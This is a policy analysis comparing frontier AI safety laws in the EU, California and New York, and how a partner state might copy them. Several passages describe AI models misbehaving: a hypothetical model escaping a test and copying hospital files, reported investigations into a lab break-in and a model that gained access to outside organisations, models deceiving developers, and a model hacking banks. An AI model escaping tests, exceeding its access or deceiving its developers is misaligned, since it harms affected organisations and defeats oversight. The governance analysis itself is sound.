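Two American states have written their own frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that both laws resemble the EU's rules in method. Under all three, the developer writes a safety framework, discloses some version of it, assesses the risks and reduces them. CSIS doubts that the EU exported this approach and attributes the similarity to companies and experts who took part in the debates on both sides of the Atlantic.

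The laws differ more on which models and incidents they cover. A partner state could therefore enact a law like SB 53, call it equivalent to the EU's rules, and leave out many of the models and incidents those rules cover.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
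| Company size | Any | Full duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
| Incidents to report | Serious cyber breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophes, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California |
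| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Models used only internally | Disputed | A summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same as California |
| Strongest measure | Recall of a model, and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Civil penalties | Civil penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat |

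New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of the EU deadlines, but not necessarily stricter. Suppose a model escapes from a test and copies files from a hospital's server, and nobody gets hurt. Under the Code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach. A company that had signed the Code would have to send a first report within five days, updates at least every four weeks after that, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem.

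Under the American definition in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the same break-in would probably not be a "critical safety incident". Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the law's catastrophe threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion. New York's 72-hour reporting period would not start unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. A country that copied only the shortest deadline would therefore receive fewer reports, even though its law would look strict.

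New York legislators replaced much of the original text of their AI safety law with California's but kept several provisions of their own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version has a shorter deadline than California's law but lacks its protection for whistleblowers, so a single score would hide where New York's law is stricter and where it is weaker.

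### A threshold that differs by one digit

Suppose a developer in Carvia trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which ten thousand H100 chips could do in about 35 days at full speed. The total is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the Act would presume that the model poses systemic risk and apply all four frontier duties. Suppose instead that Carvia's parliament copied the EU's chapter but changed only the threshold, setting it at 10^26, as California did. The model would reach only 30 percent of that threshold, and its developer would have none of the four duties.

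SB 53 narrows this gap a little by also counting later training. If the developer added more than 7 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the model would pass 10^26 and come under the law, though people might already have been using it for months.

The number of models between the two thresholds is uncertain. CSIS cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the higher threshold would exclude about 15 of 18 models. But the three largest were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025, and developers seldom publish their training compute, so the count probably misses newer models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) had already reported about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025.

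The case for the higher threshold is reasonable. A small regulator should spend its time on the most capable models, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. But a cheaper model may later be able to do something that only the largest models could do before. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. The European Commission can already bring such a model under the EU's rules by decision. A partner that raised the threshold would need the same power, or it would have to wait for its parliament to act each time.

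### Reports that nobody can check

Ukraine's 2010 law on product inspections failed because the country had no working inspectorate to apply it. A frontier AI law could also fail without a working regulator, even if AI companies sent every report on time.

A developer might tell Moldova's regulator that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with a dangerous virus. A trained evaluator would ask whether the developer had also tested a version without the refusal training, because a thief or a careless employee might use that version. The evaluator would also ask how hard the testers had tried to get the model to help. An office with two lawyers and no engineers would probably file the report without asking either question.

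Even the EU is short of people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. The signatories of a November 2026 open letter, summarised by Uuk, complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

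An unchecked report still has some value, because the company has to run tests before it can describe them, and both American laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But a regulator can punish a false statement only if the regulator or a whistleblower discovers that it is false.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most product safety law applies only once a product goes on sale. A country that copied this approach would not cover models that a developer uses only for its own work, and these can be riskier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Internal models may also have access to private code and permission to start training runs, which no outside customer would get.

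The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover testing because of its research exemption. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI over the break-in and Anthropic over a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

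The EU can at least argue that its rules cover the internal use of models, because the Code applies throughout a model's life and several provisions of the Act may extend to internal use. A partner that had enacted duties only for models "placed on the market" would have a much weaker case.

A regulator may learn little about internal models even when the law covers them. Kwon and Casper point out that the Code's detailed Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly sees the company's high-level framework. California and New York ask for regular summaries of internal risk assessments, but not for the test data behind them. They also require the developer's framework to cover decisions to use a model "extensively" inside the company, without defining the word.

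These summaries can also become outdated. A developer might assess an internal model in January, then retrain it on company code and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change could look minor to the developer, but together they would make the model much more capable, so the January assessment would no longer be accurate.

### Reporting without the power to stop a model

The Commission can fine a developer and require it to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

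California's law relies on civil penalties, which the attorney general enforces, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Under the final text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contact people, and the office that receives it does not decide whether the model is safe, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid fees. That comes to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the duty begins.

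Suppose Carvia's regulator learned that a model in the local data centre was hacking banks. If the law required only reports, the regulator could acknowledge the report, pass it on and perhaps seek a fine months later. To have the operator shut the model down the same day, it would need the stop order from the model clause. Ukraine's state aid rules had the same gap.

Having the power does not guarantee its use. By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had restricted a model.

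### Outdated annexes

The annexes to an association agreement can fall behind EU law, as Ukraine's did on roaming. A delay of a year or more does little harm in telephone pricing, but AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

The EU is already slow to revise its own text. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the computing threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Experts and EU governments had asked for a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note from earlier in the year had listed the threshold review among the Commission's priorities and put off work on the criteria for systemic risk.

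Suppose the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 and added a test of dangerous capabilities to catch smaller models. If Carvia's annex kept the old text, its regulator would keep supervising models that the EU had exempted from the frontier duties, and would have no legal basis for acting against a small model that failed the new test.

The extra workload alone could be too much for a small office. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. A regulator able to examine 15 models a year would cover about one in eleven of those 165 each year.

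### Exemptions for favoured firms

The RAISE Act exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power to researchers, without limiting that exemption to research. The Empire AI exemption is probably harmless today, because the consortium is far from being a large frontier developer. But it depends on who owns the computers, so it would still apply if they became powerful enough to be dangerous.

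The revenue threshold in both American laws has a similar weakness. A start-up with wealthy investors and few customers could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and face only the lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of internal risks.

An exemption could do much more damage in a country with a single large site. Carvia's government might exempt "strategic investors" to keep the American company's 100-megawatt data centre. Even if every other article matched the EU's text, the law would then apply to nobody who trains a frontier model. The owners of Ukraine's subsidised industries had the same kind of influence over state aid rules, and a country with one very large taxpayer would find that influence hard to resist.

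### Why an average score can mislead

Suppose ten EU rules each open the market for one group of products, and every group is worth the same in trade. A partner that adopts nine of the rules gets 90 percent of the benefit, so a compliance score of 90 percent is a fair summary.

The score may be a poor guide to safety because some dangers are weakest-link risks, whose level depends on the least protected point rather than the average. The usual example is a sea wall, where water comes in at the lowest section however high the others are.

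Frontier AI is only partly like a sea wall, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten data centres train frontier models. Each has a 1 percent chance of a severe accident in a year if it ignores the safety rules and a 0.1 percent chance if it follows them. The chance of at least one accident that year is 1 minus the chance that all ten avoid one.

| Situation | Share of sites following the rules | Chance of at least one severe accident in a year |
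|---|---|---|
| No site follows the rules | 0% | 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% |
| Nine sites follow them, and all work stays where it is | 90% | 1 − (0.999^9 × 0.99) = 1.9% |
| Nine sites follow them, and the riskiest work moves to the tenth, raising its chance of an accident to 8% | 90% | 1 − (0.999^9 × 0.92) = 8.8% |
| All ten sites follow the rules | 100% | 1 − 0.999^10 = 1.0% |

If the work stays where it is, nine compliant sites achieve about 90 percent of the possible reduction in risk, and the score is again a fair summary. Even then, the one unregulated site nearly doubles the risk compared with full compliance. If the riskiest projects move to that site, most of the improvement disappears, but the score stays at 90 percent. The score would also be misleading if the tenth site had most of the chips, so a useful measure would at least weight each site by its computing power.

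Partial rules do the most good when developers are few and cannot easily move, which is largely true of the industry today. CSIS notes that only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to keep building larger models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that the difficulty of getting enough chips also discourages secret training runs. If the EU and California supervise the main developers properly, users in Kosovo get models with the same safeguards even if Kosovo has no AI law.

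This is a good argument that partial adoption has value, but it is less convincing for models that a company keeps to itself or trains with less than 10^26 operations, and it may not hold for long. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many could come from the same few companies, but a rise that large would probably bring in new developers too.

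Even a perfect score would measure only how closely a country's rules match the EU's. The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective AI risks fall outside EU regulation* (2026) notes that EU law largely leaves out harms that build up across society from many lawful uses of AI.

### Moving the training and downloading the weights

How easily a company can escape a safety law by moving depends on what triggers the law. The RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so a company that moved its training from New York to Texas would still have to comply if New Yorkers used the model. The AI Act likewise applies to models placed on the EU market, wherever they were trained. Moving helps a company only if it is willing to give up customers in these places or plans to use the model internally.

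No frontier developer is known to have moved its training to avoid a safety law. This is weak evidence that none will, because California's law is less than a year old and the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August. The duties have so far cost little compared with a training run. A strict testing rule that delayed a release by months would give companies a stronger reason to leave.

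Governments can control access to a model much more easily while it stays on its developer's servers. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government could address the order to one company, which could close the accounts. The order also shows that a country like Moldova can depend on US government decisions for access to the best models.

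Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can stop them at the border as customs officers can stop goods. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would download in a little over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Safety checks on an open-weight model therefore have to happen before publication, usually in the country where the developer works. Carvia cannot make a developer in Hangzhou run these checks, and this gap would remain even if every associated country fully adopted the EU's rules.

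Few governments seem ready for a dangerous open-weight model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess 24 countries up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements under an indicator covering data governance, supply chain security and open-source governance together, so the figure does not show how many could deal with such a model. The share was also below 30 percent for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

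### Four remedies

The EU could offer access only to partners that adopt every duty on a short list, with no partial access for adopting some of them. For frontier AI, the duties might be to use the EU's definition of covered models, including models used internally; use the EU's definition of a serious incident; require protection of model weights against theft; and have a regulator that can examine a model and stop it.

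A short list is also easier to accept. In the earlier example of ten rules costing from 1 to 10 units, the whole package cost 55 and access was worth 80, so the government would agree only if it saw more than a 69 percent chance that the EU would keep its word. A core of the rules costing 3, 6, 8 and 9 would cost 26 in total, and a 33 percent chance would be enough. But a government that received the full reward for the core would have no reason to adopt the other six rules. The EU would have to hold back part of the reward for them, or accept that the government might never adopt them.

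Carvia's law could update automatically by referring to whatever threshold the EU currently uses, if Carvia's constitution allows this. It could also tie the threshold to the largest training run in the world. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold of a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 models in the coming years, which is a manageable number for a regulator.

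A moving limit can also stop covering a model that is as dangerous as before. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit would be 5 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover the model trained with 3 × 10^25. It would be safer to use the moving limit for expensive evaluations and keep a fixed one for incident reports and security. California's method is slower. From January 2027, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

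The EU's AI Office could supervise developers directly on Carvia's behalf, much as the EFTA authority acts for Norway in financial supervision. This would deal with the shortage of experts, and a local company would find it harder to influence an office in Brussels. The EU has been moving in this direction itself. The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. But Carvia would hand power to an institution in which it has no vote, and the AI Office, which has too few evaluators for the EU's own needs, would struggle to take on more countries. Someone in Carvia would also need the legal authority to enter the data centre and carry out a stop order.

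Training and shared testing facilities for regulators are the least controversial remedy, and the case studies from Ukraine suggest that they can work where nobody powerful objects. New York divides the cost of its new office among the large developers it supervises. Under the same arrangement in Carvia, one company would pay the whole cost, and the regulator would lose its budget if that company left. The EU or a group of host countries could avoid this by collecting the money in a common fund.

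Moldova could also borrow a rule from New York's law. If the state accepts a federal standard for incident reports, a developer can follow that standard but must send New York a copy of each report at the same time. Moldova could accept reports written for the AI Office on the same terms. It would then learn about a dangerous model as soon as the AI Office did, without designing its own form or arguing with a company about what counts as an incident.

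A copy of the report might be enough for Moldova, which has no frontier developer to inspect. Carvia hosts 100,000 chips, and help for its regulator would achieve little if the law exempted the company that operates them or gave nobody the power to stop a training run. For such a country, the indivisible core should come first.
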